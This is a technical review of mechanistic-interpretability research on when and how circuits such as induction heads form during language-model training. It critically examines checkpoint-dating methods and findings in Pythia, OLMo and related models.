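Barak and colleagues found the opposite in their parity experiments, where starting weights strongly affected the timing and very wide networks learned no faster. Dong attributes the difference to noise, which can hide the weak average signal when batches are small. But Barak's team used batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, a range that includes Dong's batch size of 64, so batch size alone may not explain the difference.

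### Practice on another task

Dong also tested whether earlier training on something else helps or hinders a circuit. Small transformers with 32 heads first learned to copy tokens from various fixed distances. They then moved on to a target task that gave no partial credit. Six runs in each condition gave these medians:

| Steps of copying practice | Heads still uncommitted | Steps to learn the target |
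|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 2,850 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 | 8 | 2,000 |
| 16,000 | 5 | 14,500 |

A small amount of training on copying nearly halved the time the model took to learn the target task. Dong's explanation is that copying produced heads that attended to particular distances, which the model could then use for the target task. This would be an example of what Nanda and colleagues called "evolution", in which a part first forms because it is useful for something else.

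Longer practice left fewer heads free to learn anything new. But the last figure is uncertain, because in a separate test a network with 40,000 steps of practice needed only 4,500 steps to learn the target.

Similar delays occurred in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Dong trained it on plain text mixed with passages of repeated tokens, which induction helps predict. When these passages made up 26% or less of the data, none of 12 runs formed an induction circuit. At 28%, four of five runs did.

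Starting the repeated passages later also made the circuit slower to form. It took about 506 steps when the passages were present from the start and 1,108 when they followed 600 steps of ordinary text. After 3,600 steps of ordinary text, the circuit did not form within another 4,400 steps, even though the loss on ordinary text had been falling smoothly.

Resetting the query and key weights to random values restored the model's ability to learn the circuit in all six runs, while resetting the value and output weights did not help in any. The model's attention heads were apparently already being used for other patterns, much as BERT missed its usual jump in syntactic attention after a long penalty. Having free heads may therefore matter as much as partial credit. These runs used far less text than normal language-model training, so the 26% threshold and the deadline may not hold generally.

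### Ablating parts in Pythia

Dong looked for all-or-nothing circuits in language models by ablating individual heads in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The tests covered seven abilities, including copying, counting and subject–verb agreement, at five checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000. That makes 105 combinations of model, ability and checkpoint, although the preprint reports 120. In 32 cases, the ability was present and at least two heads seemed individually necessary.

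Ablating one of these heads left a median of 17% of the ability, while ablating a random head left it intact. Dong compared this with a simple version of partial credit, in which each of *K* parts contributes an equal share. Removing one would then leave 1 − 1/K of the ability, or between 50% and 83%. All 32 results were lower than predicted.

This result is less decisive than it looks. Dong counted a head as a part only if ablating it alone destroyed the ability, which biased the selection toward large losses. The 32 cases also came from repeated tests of just three models, so the reported probability of a chance result, about two in ten billion, is too low.

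Ablating a finished circuit also shows which parts it depends on now, but not how much those parts contributed at half strength earlier in training. In the two-part product example, removing either finished part reduces the output to zero, even though two parts at half strength already produce a quarter of the target output.

The number of necessary heads also changed during training. Soon after copying appeared in the smallest model, Dong found exactly two necessary heads, the previous-token head and the induction head. By the end of training, no single head was necessary in the models with 410 million and one billion parameters, and accuracy stayed at 95% whichever head Dong removed. Other heads could apparently take over, as in the small models that Singh and colleagues studied.

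### Cheap stages before an expensive last step

In the preprint, Dong writes that circuit assembly in language models is "staged precisely where partial credit does exist". Parts that are useful by themselves form early, and the all-or-nothing step comes last.

The previous-token head is one such early part. Dong measured when its attention score crossed a threshold in five Pythia models and found that the induction score crossed the same threshold after about 1.24 times as many steps. This ratio predicted when the induction score would cross in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%.

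This regular timing is consistent with staged formation, but it does not prove that the first head causes the second to form. Dong tried four times to test this by changing the strength of the previous-token head, but none of the tests gave a clear answer because several heads in the models performed the same function. The clamping experiments provide more direct evidence, though only in small transformers.

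Dong's estimates suggest that the last step is much easier in language models than in the parity task. Adding one part to the parity task made the wait at least 11 times longer, while the timing in Pythia implies a factor of only about 1.26 per added part. Dong concludes that language models do not find their circuits by blind search, because the useful early stages leave only a small joint step.

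## How a circuit is found and dated across training

To claim that one part of a circuit formed before another, researchers need a date for each. They usually get it in five steps:

1. Find the circuit in the finished model, by ablation or by activation patching.
2. Choose a measure of how far the circuit has formed.
3. Apply the measure to earlier checkpoints.
4. Set a threshold.
5. Read off the *formation date*, the first checkpoint at which the measure reaches the threshold.

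*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", then copies one head's output from the plural run into the singular one. If the model switches from "is" to "are", that head carries information about grammatical number. Patching uses a value the head actually produces, unlike setting the output to zero.

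The remaining steps look mechanical, but the choice of threshold can reverse the order of two parts. Here is an invented example, in which the measure is the share of attention that each head gives to the right position:

| Step | Previous-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 3,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 4,000 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
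| 6,000 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The previous-token head is dated to step 2,000 with a threshold of 0.3, step 4,000 with 0.5, and step 6,000 with 0.7. The induction head is dated to step 4,000 with all three. The threshold therefore determines whether the previous-token head is dated before the induction head, at the same step, or after it. Each date also stands for an interval, since "step 4,000" means some time between steps 3,000 and 4,000.

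The same thing happens with real models. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, counted *first-token heads*, which attend mostly to the first token of the text whatever it is. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses only about one of its seven billion parameters for each token. The table shows how many billions of tokens each model had read when first-token heads reached a given share of all its heads:

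| Share of heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 30% | 80 | 264 | 104 |
| 50% | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| 70% | never | 264 | 1,677 |

Pythia is the first model, by a wide margin, in which 10% of heads are first-token heads, but it reaches 50% after OLMo. Its 30% date depends on a single head. At 21 billion tokens, 38 of its 128 heads (29.7%) were first-token heads, and one more would have moved that date from 80 billion tokens to 21 billion.

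### Attention patterns

Attention patterns take the least compute to measure, because they only require running the model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses a head's *selectivity*, which is its attention to the position of interest divided by a baseline for other positions. The paper counts a head as part of the induction circuit when its selectivity reaches 50, and as part of the previous-token circuit when it reaches 100.

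These selectivity scores are hard to interpret because their baseline is unclear. The stated baseline is an even spread of attention, which is 1/255 on sequences of 256 tokens. A head with a selectivity of 50 would then give its target about 20% of its attention, and no head could score above 255. But the preprint reports a score of 98 million for one previous-token head, so the calculation must have used another baseline, perhaps the head's own attention to other positions, which can be close to zero. If so, two heads with a selectivity of 50 may give the target very different shares of their attention.

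Before applying this screen, the method looks for heads whose output depends on the content of the text. It collects a head's outputs over 2,000 examples and finds the independent directions in which they vary, by singular value decomposition. If direction *i* accounts for a share pᵢ of the total squared size, the *participation ratio* is

PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

It works as an effective number of directions. Four equal shares give 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2.

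This spectral signal can give an earlier date than selectivity. In one of Pythia 1B's induction heads, Xu found that the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, when the head's induction selectivity was only 0.2. But a high ratio does not reveal what the head does. Heads in Pythia's first layer start training with a ratio of about 60 because random attention mixes many tokens. A selectivity score identifies a pattern, but only one the researcher has thought to look for, and it cannot show whether the rest of the model uses what the head copies.

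### When patterns and ablations disagree

Ablation tests whether the model uses a group of heads. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) compared the two measures during training. For the paper's *closure* test, Xu took heads that belonged to a class in the finished model, set their outputs to zero at an earlier checkpoint, and did the same with five random groups of equal size. The effects below are differences from the random groups, in standard deviations of the random results. Damage is negative for accuracy and positive for loss.

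| Model and step | Heads | Selectivity | Effect on accuracy | Effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, 1,000 | First-token | 0.6 | −6.1 | +0.4 |
| Pythia 1B, 256 | First-token | 1.0 | +0.9 | −1.8 |
| Pythia 1B, 512 | Previous-token | 74 | +1.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B, 3,000 | First-token | 8.7 | −8.0 | +3.5 |
| OLMoE, 100,000 | First-token | 29.6 | −6.1 | −0.1 |
| OLMoE, 200,000 | First-token | 187 | −5.8 | −0.1 |

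Dating by attention would place previous-token heads earlier, and first-token heads later, than dating by ablation would. In Pythia 1B at step 512, the previous-token heads had a clear attention pattern, but ablating them left accuracy about the same and lowered the loss. In OLMo 1B at step 1,000, the heads that would become first-token heads already mattered for accuracy, although they gave the first token less attention than the baseline. The two dates are far apart in OLMoE, where ablation hurt accuracy at the earliest checkpoint tested, at 20 billion tokens, but average selectivity passed 30 only after 419 billion.

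The OLMo ablation shows that the model depended on these heads before they attended to the first token. Xu describes this as function without form, but the ablation doesn't show that the heads were already serving their later function. They were probably useful for some other reason and began attending to the first token afterwards.

The Pythia result is consistent with a partly formed induction circuit. At that checkpoint, the head that later became the strongest induction head had a selectivity of only 3.9, so the previous-token heads were copying information that it could not yet use. Whether this is evidence against partial credit depends on the test text, because previous-token heads are useful alone on ordinary text but not on random sequences. Xu used both kinds of text in the study and does not specify which was used in these checkpoint tests.

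The statistics are also rough, because five random groups give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Xu treats 1.8 standard deviations from the average as the minimum for a meaningful effect, but if the random results follow a bell curve, a sixth random group would land at least that far away about 18% of the time. It would land at least 6.1 standard deviations away, as the OLMo result does, about 0.5% of the time. The OLMo result is therefore unlikely to be chance, although it is one of eleven such tests and appears only in accuracy.

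The effect of ablating random heads in Pythia 1B can vary widely between groups. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, ablating one random group raised accuracy on repeated sequences from 4.05% to 36.05%, while ablating eight other groups gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.30%. The earlier comparison in which ablating random heads raised accuracy to 4.40% used a single group, so it is weak evidence about how random ablation affects accuracy.

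The apparent damage from an ablation also depends on the score used. When Xu ablated nine heads in the finished Pythia 1B, the average raw score of the correct token fell from 12.19 to 9.19 and accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, but the loss rose by only 0.05. The small rise in loss implies that most of the fall in raw score was a uniform drop across all tokens, which doesn't change the predictions. This is a simpler explanation than Xu's, which is that later layers rebuild much of what the heads contributed. Xu recommends the raw score as the main indicator, but the drop in accuracy is better evidence of damage.

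Yongzhong Xu is the only author of this closure study, of *Spectral Probe-Circuits* and of *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*. All three are preprints with no listed journal or conference and no sign of peer review. They also share models and methods, so they do not independently confirm each other.

### Features shared between checkpoints

Attention patterns and ablations measure whole heads. Researchers use a *crosscoder* to find smaller units called features, which are directions in a model's activations. It builds one dictionary of features for several checkpoints, so they can follow a feature through training without matching up separate dictionaries.

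For a given piece of text, each feature *i* has one strength fᵢ, which all the checkpoints share, and a separate direction dᵢ for each checkpoint. The crosscoder reconstructs the activations at checkpoint *c* as

x̂(c) = f₁d₁(c) + f₂d₂(c) + … + b(c),

where b(c) is a constant. Its training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising the total size of the terms, so it describes each activation with few features. If a feature's direction has almost no length at some checkpoint, the feature is absent there.

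*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used this method to study how models learn subject-verb agreement. The researchers fitted dictionaries of 16,384 features to the middle layer of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B, using two or three checkpoints at a time. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or the activations had changed markedly.

They then estimated each feature's *indirect effect*, which is how much removing it would shift the model from the correct verb towards the wrong one. To compare checkpoints, they divided the size of a feature's effect at each one by the total over all of them. A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 would get shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. These are some of the features in Pythia 1B:

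| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The main finding is that features for broader grammatical groups replaced features for particular word pieces. This continued after accuracy had levelled off, so a researcher who looked only at task performance would have missed it. In BLOOM, detectors that worked across several languages later replaced some that worked for one.

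The method only shows whether a feature matters at the checkpoints included in the dictionary, so the preposition feature could have formed at any time after 4 billion tokens. The shares also ignore the sign of an effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another appears to matter in the same way at both. Gradients only approximate the effect of removing a feature. A feature is also a representation, so its date does not show when the circuit that computes it formed.

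### Task scores and the output weights

A task score is the most direct measure of an ability, but it depends on the whole path from input to output. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the last step of that path, where the model applies the *unembedding* matrix. This matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the model takes the dot product of its final hidden state with each row to get that token's score.

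Training changes both the hidden state *h* and the row *w*, so the change in a score between two checkpoints has three terms:

Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

For example, suppose the hidden state is (1, 2) and the row for "are" minus the row for "is" is (1, −1). The difference in scores is −1, so "is" scores higher. If the difference between the rows later becomes (−1, 1), the same hidden state gives "are" the higher score. The task score improves even though the earlier layers have learned nothing new.

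He and colleagues found such a case in Pythia 1B. At step 1,000, the model gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When they applied the unembedding from the end of training to the same hidden state, "are" had the higher probability.

They also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from the hidden state. In Pythia 6.9B at step 512, a probe classified the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model chose the right verb no more often than chance. Applying the unembedding from any other intermediate checkpoint to those hidden states did not improve the verb choice. The unembedding developing late therefore cannot fully explain the model's failure, and the hidden states probably had to change as well.

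The evidence of a lag is stronger for ordinary prediction. Decoding Pythia 1B's hidden states from step 256 with the unembedding from step 1,000, instead of the one from step 256, lowered the loss by 1.50.

To find out when the unembedding develops, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its rows at 32 checkpoints, treating each token's row as an activation. In Pythia, the features changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. Around the same time, word categories such as animal names became recognisable from the rows alone.

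They then trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. Each fourfold increase in its learning rate halved the step at which the typical feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. The gap between the probe and the model's own predictions closed by step 2,048 with the slowest unembedding and by step 1,024 in the other runs. The final losses differed by no more than 0.06, so a researcher could get different dates for an ability from models that end up almost equally good. But they ran each setting only once, and the unembedding made up about 42% of these small models, compared with about 10% of Pythia 1B.

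A probe has the opposite weakness to a task score, since it can detect information that the model never uses. Agreement among a probe, a task score and an ablation is better evidence that a circuit is working than any one of them alone.

### The local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient* describes how tightly the loss constrains the weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. Researchers can use it without guessing what the circuit does.

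The coefficient, λ, describes how the volume of a region of weight settings shrinks. The region contains all settings near the current one whose loss is at most ε higher, and as ε shrinks, its volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, and loss a² + b², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is a² and *b* has no effect, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. The coefficient rises when more weights have to take particular values, which often happens when a model builds new structure.

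For a real network, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The estimate can change while the loss is flat, which can be a sign that the network is reorganising. It doesn't show what has changed, and a circuit can form without a visible change in λ if another part of the model becomes simpler at the same time. The theory also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true in the middle of training. The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings.

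Restricted and excluded loss, by contrast, track one algorithm that researchers already know.

### Changes that look too abrupt or too smooth

An all-or-nothing score can turn steady progress into a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right independently, and the score counts only perfect answers:

| Accuracy per token | Perfect answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
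| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% |

An ability is called emergent when small models lack it and larger models suddenly have it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these sudden jumps come from the scoring method and become smooth when the score gives credit for nearly correct answers. They compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model.

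Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that for some abilities, performance stays at chance until the model's training loss falls below a certain level, even when it is measured with continuous scores. The loss is itself continuous, and it drops suddenly when an induction circuit forms. But a continuous score still depends on the unembedding, so it doesn't show where the change took place.

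Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a gradual change look like a jump. Xu describes a sharp transition in OLMo 1B, where first-token heads went from 7.4% to 70.3% of all heads between neighbouring checkpoints in the study. The model trained on 147 billion tokens between those checkpoints, about half as many as Pythia 1B trained on in total, so the rise may have been steady.

Wide spacing between checkpoints can also make the estimated date too late. In the main series of Pythia checkpoints, no induction head exceeds the selectivity threshold of 50 until 6.3 billion tokens. But a separate check in the same preprint included a checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, where the strongest head already had a selectivity of 125. The date from the main series is three times as late only because that series has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens.

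Averaging over many skills hides real jumps, as in five-digit addition. If a skill affects one token in a thousand and suddenly lowers the loss on those tokens by 1, the average loss falls by only 0.001. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) addresses this with a method called POLCA, which Bayazit and colleagues describe as using patterns in the training loss to find sudden changes shared by conceptually similar examples. Bayazit and colleagues saw a simple version of the problem in their data. Pythia 1B's overall accuracy on agreement rose from about chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, with only a small bend at 1 billion. The bend suggested that the model had learned agreement with irregular plurals by then, and harder sentences with distracting clauses later.

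Averaging over training runs can also make an ability seem to form gradually when it forms abruptly in every run. If five runs with different random seeds jump from 0 to 1 at steps 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 respectively, their average rises by 0.2 at each of those steps. But the date from a single run may be a fluke. Xu's comparison includes only one run each of Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, so some of the difference between their dates could come from the seeds.

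Seeds also affect where the circuit forms. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports on a 51-million-parameter model trained from six seeds to retrieve a code word mentioned earlier in the text. With one seed, the main heads were all in the first layer, and ablating four of them at step 800 reduced accuracy from 98% to 40%. With another, the method picked out heads in the last two layers. Ablating heads in those later positions had no effect on the first model, but ablating the first model's positions in the second model hurt it as much as ablating the heads the method had picked there. Researchers therefore have to find the circuit separately in each run before they can compare dates.

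### Searching backwards from the finished circuit

Researchers usually start from the finished model and trace back through training only the parts it still uses. Suppose head P performs a task from step 2,000 and head Q gradually replaces it, taking over completely by step 6,000. A researcher who finds Q in the finished model and traces it back will date the circuit to around step 5,000. The researcher will miss P, and the ability will seem to appear 3,000 steps before the circuit that produces it.

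To avoid this, Xu also screened every head at every checkpoint. Of all the induction heads present either when the circuit first appeared or in the finished model, only about a third were present at both points. In OLMoE, the two strongest heads at the first checkpoint had selectivities of 165 and 156, which later fell to 3 and 1, so tracing the final four heads backwards would miss both.

The date assigned to a circuit can also fall almost anywhere in training, depending on how much of the final circuit has to be present. OLMo 1B finished with three induction heads. One had passed the threshold by 2 billion tokens, two by 10 billion, and all three only at the end of training, after about 3 trillion.

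This bias directly affects the intricacy argument. If a temporary part helped build the circuit and then disappeared, a backward search will find a set of parts that depend on each other and no trace of their earlier support. Screening every checkpoint reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the screen still tests for the attention pattern of a finished induction head and would miss a temporary part that worked without that pattern.

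## What checkpoints of language models show

Clamping and blocking are practical mainly in small models. For models trained on ordinary text, most evidence about how circuits form comes from comparing checkpoints. In an early study of this kind, Olsson and colleagues compared 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

### The bump in the loss

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Early in training the gap was below 0.15 nats, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens it rose to roughly 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the probability of the correct token is typically 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

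Induction heads formed in the same window of training as the bump in the loss, a stretch where the loss fell faster than just before. One-layer models showed neither change.

The effects on individual tokens point to induction in particular. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A circuit that repeats earlier sequences would cause this mistake, but a general improvement in language modelling would not.

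The evidence that the change was abrupt is stronger for small models than for large ones. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots of each model with one to six layers, and saw the change between about 1 and 3 billion tokens. They saved only 14 or 15 snapshots of each of the six larger models, mostly at step numbers that doubled each time. For four of the six, only one snapshot falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so a steady rise across that interval would look the same as a jump.

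They also concluded that no scheduled change in the training settings had caused the bump, but the learning rate of the small models rose until 1.5 billion tokens, which is inside their window.

To test the causal link, they changed the architecture. In the altered models, every head could mix neighbouring keys directly, so an induction head could work without a previous-token head:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

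Each head learned its own value of *s* between 0 and 1. With this change, even one-layer models showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This agrees with the product example, where supplying one part lets the others develop sooner. The result is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, although easier access to the previous token could also help other mechanisms.

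Ablations by Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads provide almost all of the gain from earlier text in small models made only of attention layers. In small models that also have MLPs (layers of neurons between the attention layers), the ablations show that induction heads contribute, but are weaker evidence that they provide most of the gain. For larger models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations, so their evidence for this claim is correlational. They suggest that models might instead be learning to combine attention layers in general at this point in training. Induction heads and other two-layer circuits would then appear together, and each could contribute to the gain.

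### Two working circuits that training joined

The clearest record of staged formation in a language model comes from a circuit for German text in Pythia 70M. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) describes late-layer neurons that recognise common German *trigrams*, sequences of three tokens, and help predict what follows them. In the finished model, these neurons work only when a neuron in an earlier layer, which responds to German text in general, is active.

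They measured how well this German neuron distinguished German from English text with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. To find out whether the model used the neuron, they replaced its activation with its average on English text. The later layers then received the signal that they would get if the text were English. This is how the circuit developed:

| Checkpoint | State of the parts | Effect of ablating the German neuron |
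|---|---|---|
| About 10 | The model learns most of the trigrams and starts to detect German | Negligible on the trigrams |
| 20 | The German neuron has an F1 score above 0.9 | Loss on German text rises by 0.4% |
| 30 | The German neuron has an F1 score of 0.97 | Effect on the trigrams begins to grow |
| 100 | Both parts are in place | Loss on German text rises by over 10% |
| Late in training | Both parts are in place | Loss on the trigrams more than doubles |

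Quirke and colleagues give checkpoint numbers instead of training steps. If they count all 154 public Pythia checkpoints from zero, checkpoint 10 is step 512, checkpoint 30 is step 20,000 and checkpoint 100 is step 90,000. With that numbering, the parts would have formed in the first few thousand steps, and the connection between them would have grown over most of the remaining 140,000 steps.

At checkpoint 20, the model already predicted these trigrams nearly as well as it ever would, with little contribution from the German neuron. The finished circuit needs both of its parts, so ablating only the finished model would wrongly suggest that good predictions had always depended on that neuron.

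The trigram circuit and the German neuron were both useful before training connected them, though the evidence is stronger for the trigram circuit, which clearly lowered the loss by itself. The German neuron directly raises the probability of common German words without the trigram neurons, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 had only a small effect. Quirke and colleagues also found 229 other neurons that detected German with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training, most of which had lost the ability by checkpoint 15. They ablated these neurons one at a time, so each may have seemed useless because the others could do the same job.

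The reason training connected the two circuits is less clear, since the loss on the trigrams hardly fell as the connection formed. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the connection reduces interference. A model represents more patterns than it has neurons, so text in another language can partly activate a neuron meant for a German trigram. If that neuron also requires the German neuron to be active, it will disturb the model's predictions less often.

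An invented example shows how such a connection could grow by small steps. Suppose a trigram neuron receives 3 units of input from its trigram and *g* units from the German neuron. Its threshold is 2 + *g*, and its output is the total input minus the threshold:

| g | Output on German text | Output with the German neuron ablated | Output on English text that resembles the trigram |
|---|---|---|---|
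| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As *g* and the threshold grow together, the output on German text stays the same, but the neuron interferes less with English text. Each small increase therefore helps, even though the loss on German trigrams does not change. To check whether this happened in Pythia, researchers would have to measure the benefit on text in other languages.

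The study also covers only one neuron in one small model, and Quirke and colleagues chose trigrams that depend strongly on that neuron in the finished model. The early jump coincided with a general improvement in the model's predictions, which they think the rising learning rate may partly explain. The slow joining of the two circuits is harder to explain this way, because it continued long afterwards.

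### The same tasks in models of different sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits for four tasks through Pythia's whole training run of 300 billion tokens:

| Task | Example | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any number above 32 |
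| Pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
| Agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

One study searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and tested the related abilities in models with up to 12 billion. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. The greater-than ability followed immediately, and *successor heads*, which continue sequences such as Thursday, Friday, appeared at around the same time. *Name-mover heads*, which copy the correct name in the indirect-object task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models improved at that task or just before.

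Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks earlier. On the greater-than task, all models with at least 160 million parameters improved at about the same rate. On the indirect-object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills they need most often to predict the training text. This would explain why Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data, learn the same skills at similar times. But these models also share the order of the data and the number of tokens per step, so the agreement between sizes can't show whether the timing depends on how often a skill is needed or on other features of the training setup.

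Their method may also make the parts seem to form closer to the time when the model learned the task than they really did. They searched for a circuit at each checkpoint, then added up the scores of the heads inside it. They acknowledge that such a search can find little before the model can do the task. A name-mover head that existed well before the model could use it might therefore be missing from the early circuits.

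The circuits' components kept changing after the circuits had formed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its function near the end of training, as another head took it over. Performance on the tasks stayed stable. Circuits in larger models generally changed less between checkpoints, although the pronoun circuits sometimes changed considerably even late in training.

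The search method may produce some of this turnover. It looks for the smallest circuit that achieves at least 80% of the model's performance, so a slight change in two heads' scores could swap one for the other. The name-mover and successor heads are better evidence of real change, because separate tests showed their behaviour strengthening and weakening.

To check whether the algorithm stayed the same as the heads changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out three steps in the indirect-object circuit:

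1. Induction heads, and in most models duplicate-token heads, detect that a name has occurred before.
2. *S-inhibition heads* use this information to direct later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the other name to the output, while *copy-suppression heads* lower the score of the repeated one.

For each step, ablating the relevant heads generally had more than 50% of the effect of ablating everything that could influence the same point, and more than 70% for the heads in the last step. These ratios did not shift dramatically during training. This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist when the heads that carry it out change. But the tests were run only after every type of head was present, so they do not show what the model did with a partly formed circuit.

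The circuit for this task formed at a similar point in a different model family. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed OLMo-2 1B through about 4 trillion tokens of training. Its measure of how much the task depended on the circuit was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage, but only 9–13% after a final stage on selected text with a falling learning rate. Ablating the circuit only in the finished model would therefore have made it look almost unnecessary, although the model had relied on it for nearly all of its training.

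### Dates in three architectures

Xu compared the order of formation in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The dates below are in billions of tokens:

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint examined | 0.002 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 30 heads that attend to their own position | 6 | 52 | 20 |
| 30 previous-token heads | 6 | 117 | 20 |
| Half of all heads attend to the first token | 300 | 264 | 419 |

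Only the last place in the order is the same in all three models. The milestones can't show whether induction heads or previous-token heads formed first, because the table compares three induction heads with 30 previous-token heads, and a single previous-token head can be enough for induction. OLMo reaches the induction-head milestone long before the previous-token one, but this doesn't contradict the two-step account of the circuit.

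The timing differences between models are also uncertain. OLMoE passed three milestones by its first public checkpoint, so it could have reached them much earlier than 20 billion tokens. Pythia's date of 6 billion tokens may be too late because of the gap in its checkpoints, and OLMo had its first induction head well before its third. These dates do not rule out that all three models formed their first induction head after a similar amount of text.

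Xu treats the comparison between Pythia and OLMo as a test of the training data, since both use all their weights for every token, unlike OLMoE. But their architectures differ in other ways, including that OLMo has twice as many attention heads. One training run per model is not enough to tell which difference matters.

The order in which layers acquired first-token heads was more consistent. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere, often to the first token. The timing differed among the three models, but in all of them these heads appeared first in middle layers and never in the first two layers. In OLMo, layer 4 had one after 10 billion tokens, but layer 2 had none until 264 billion.

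Few other public models have checkpoints early enough to show the order in which the first circuits form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) estimates, based on earlier studies, that induction heads appear after 64 million to 3 billion tokens. According to the paper, the earliest checkpoint of some OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late to show them forming. He and colleagues found that Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000, and that SmolLM3's checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart. Pythia has ten checkpoints from step 1 to step 512, so much of what researchers know about the earliest stages comes from this one family. Even Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, around when its induction heads form.

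### Later circuits for tasks and facts

Other circuits form well after induction heads. One example is *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact description of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) looked for both types of head at eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Accuracy on tasks with a few examples began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising.

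The paper takes the delay as a sign that function-vector heads implement a more complex mechanism. But a mechanism could also form late because it helps with fewer tokens, so late formation alone does not show that it is complex. The heads' scores also rose gradually from step 16,000 to the end of training, so a higher threshold would place their formation later.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies a circuit that labels sentences with arbitrary words. A prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then end with a new complaint. About twenty *writer heads* add the type of each example sentence to the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety *reader heads* find the labels whose type matches the new sentence and copy them. The reader heads work like induction heads, but match the type of a sentence instead of an exact token.

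The circuit also has a gate, in which early heads detect whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the readers attend to the start of the prompt and the model favours no label.

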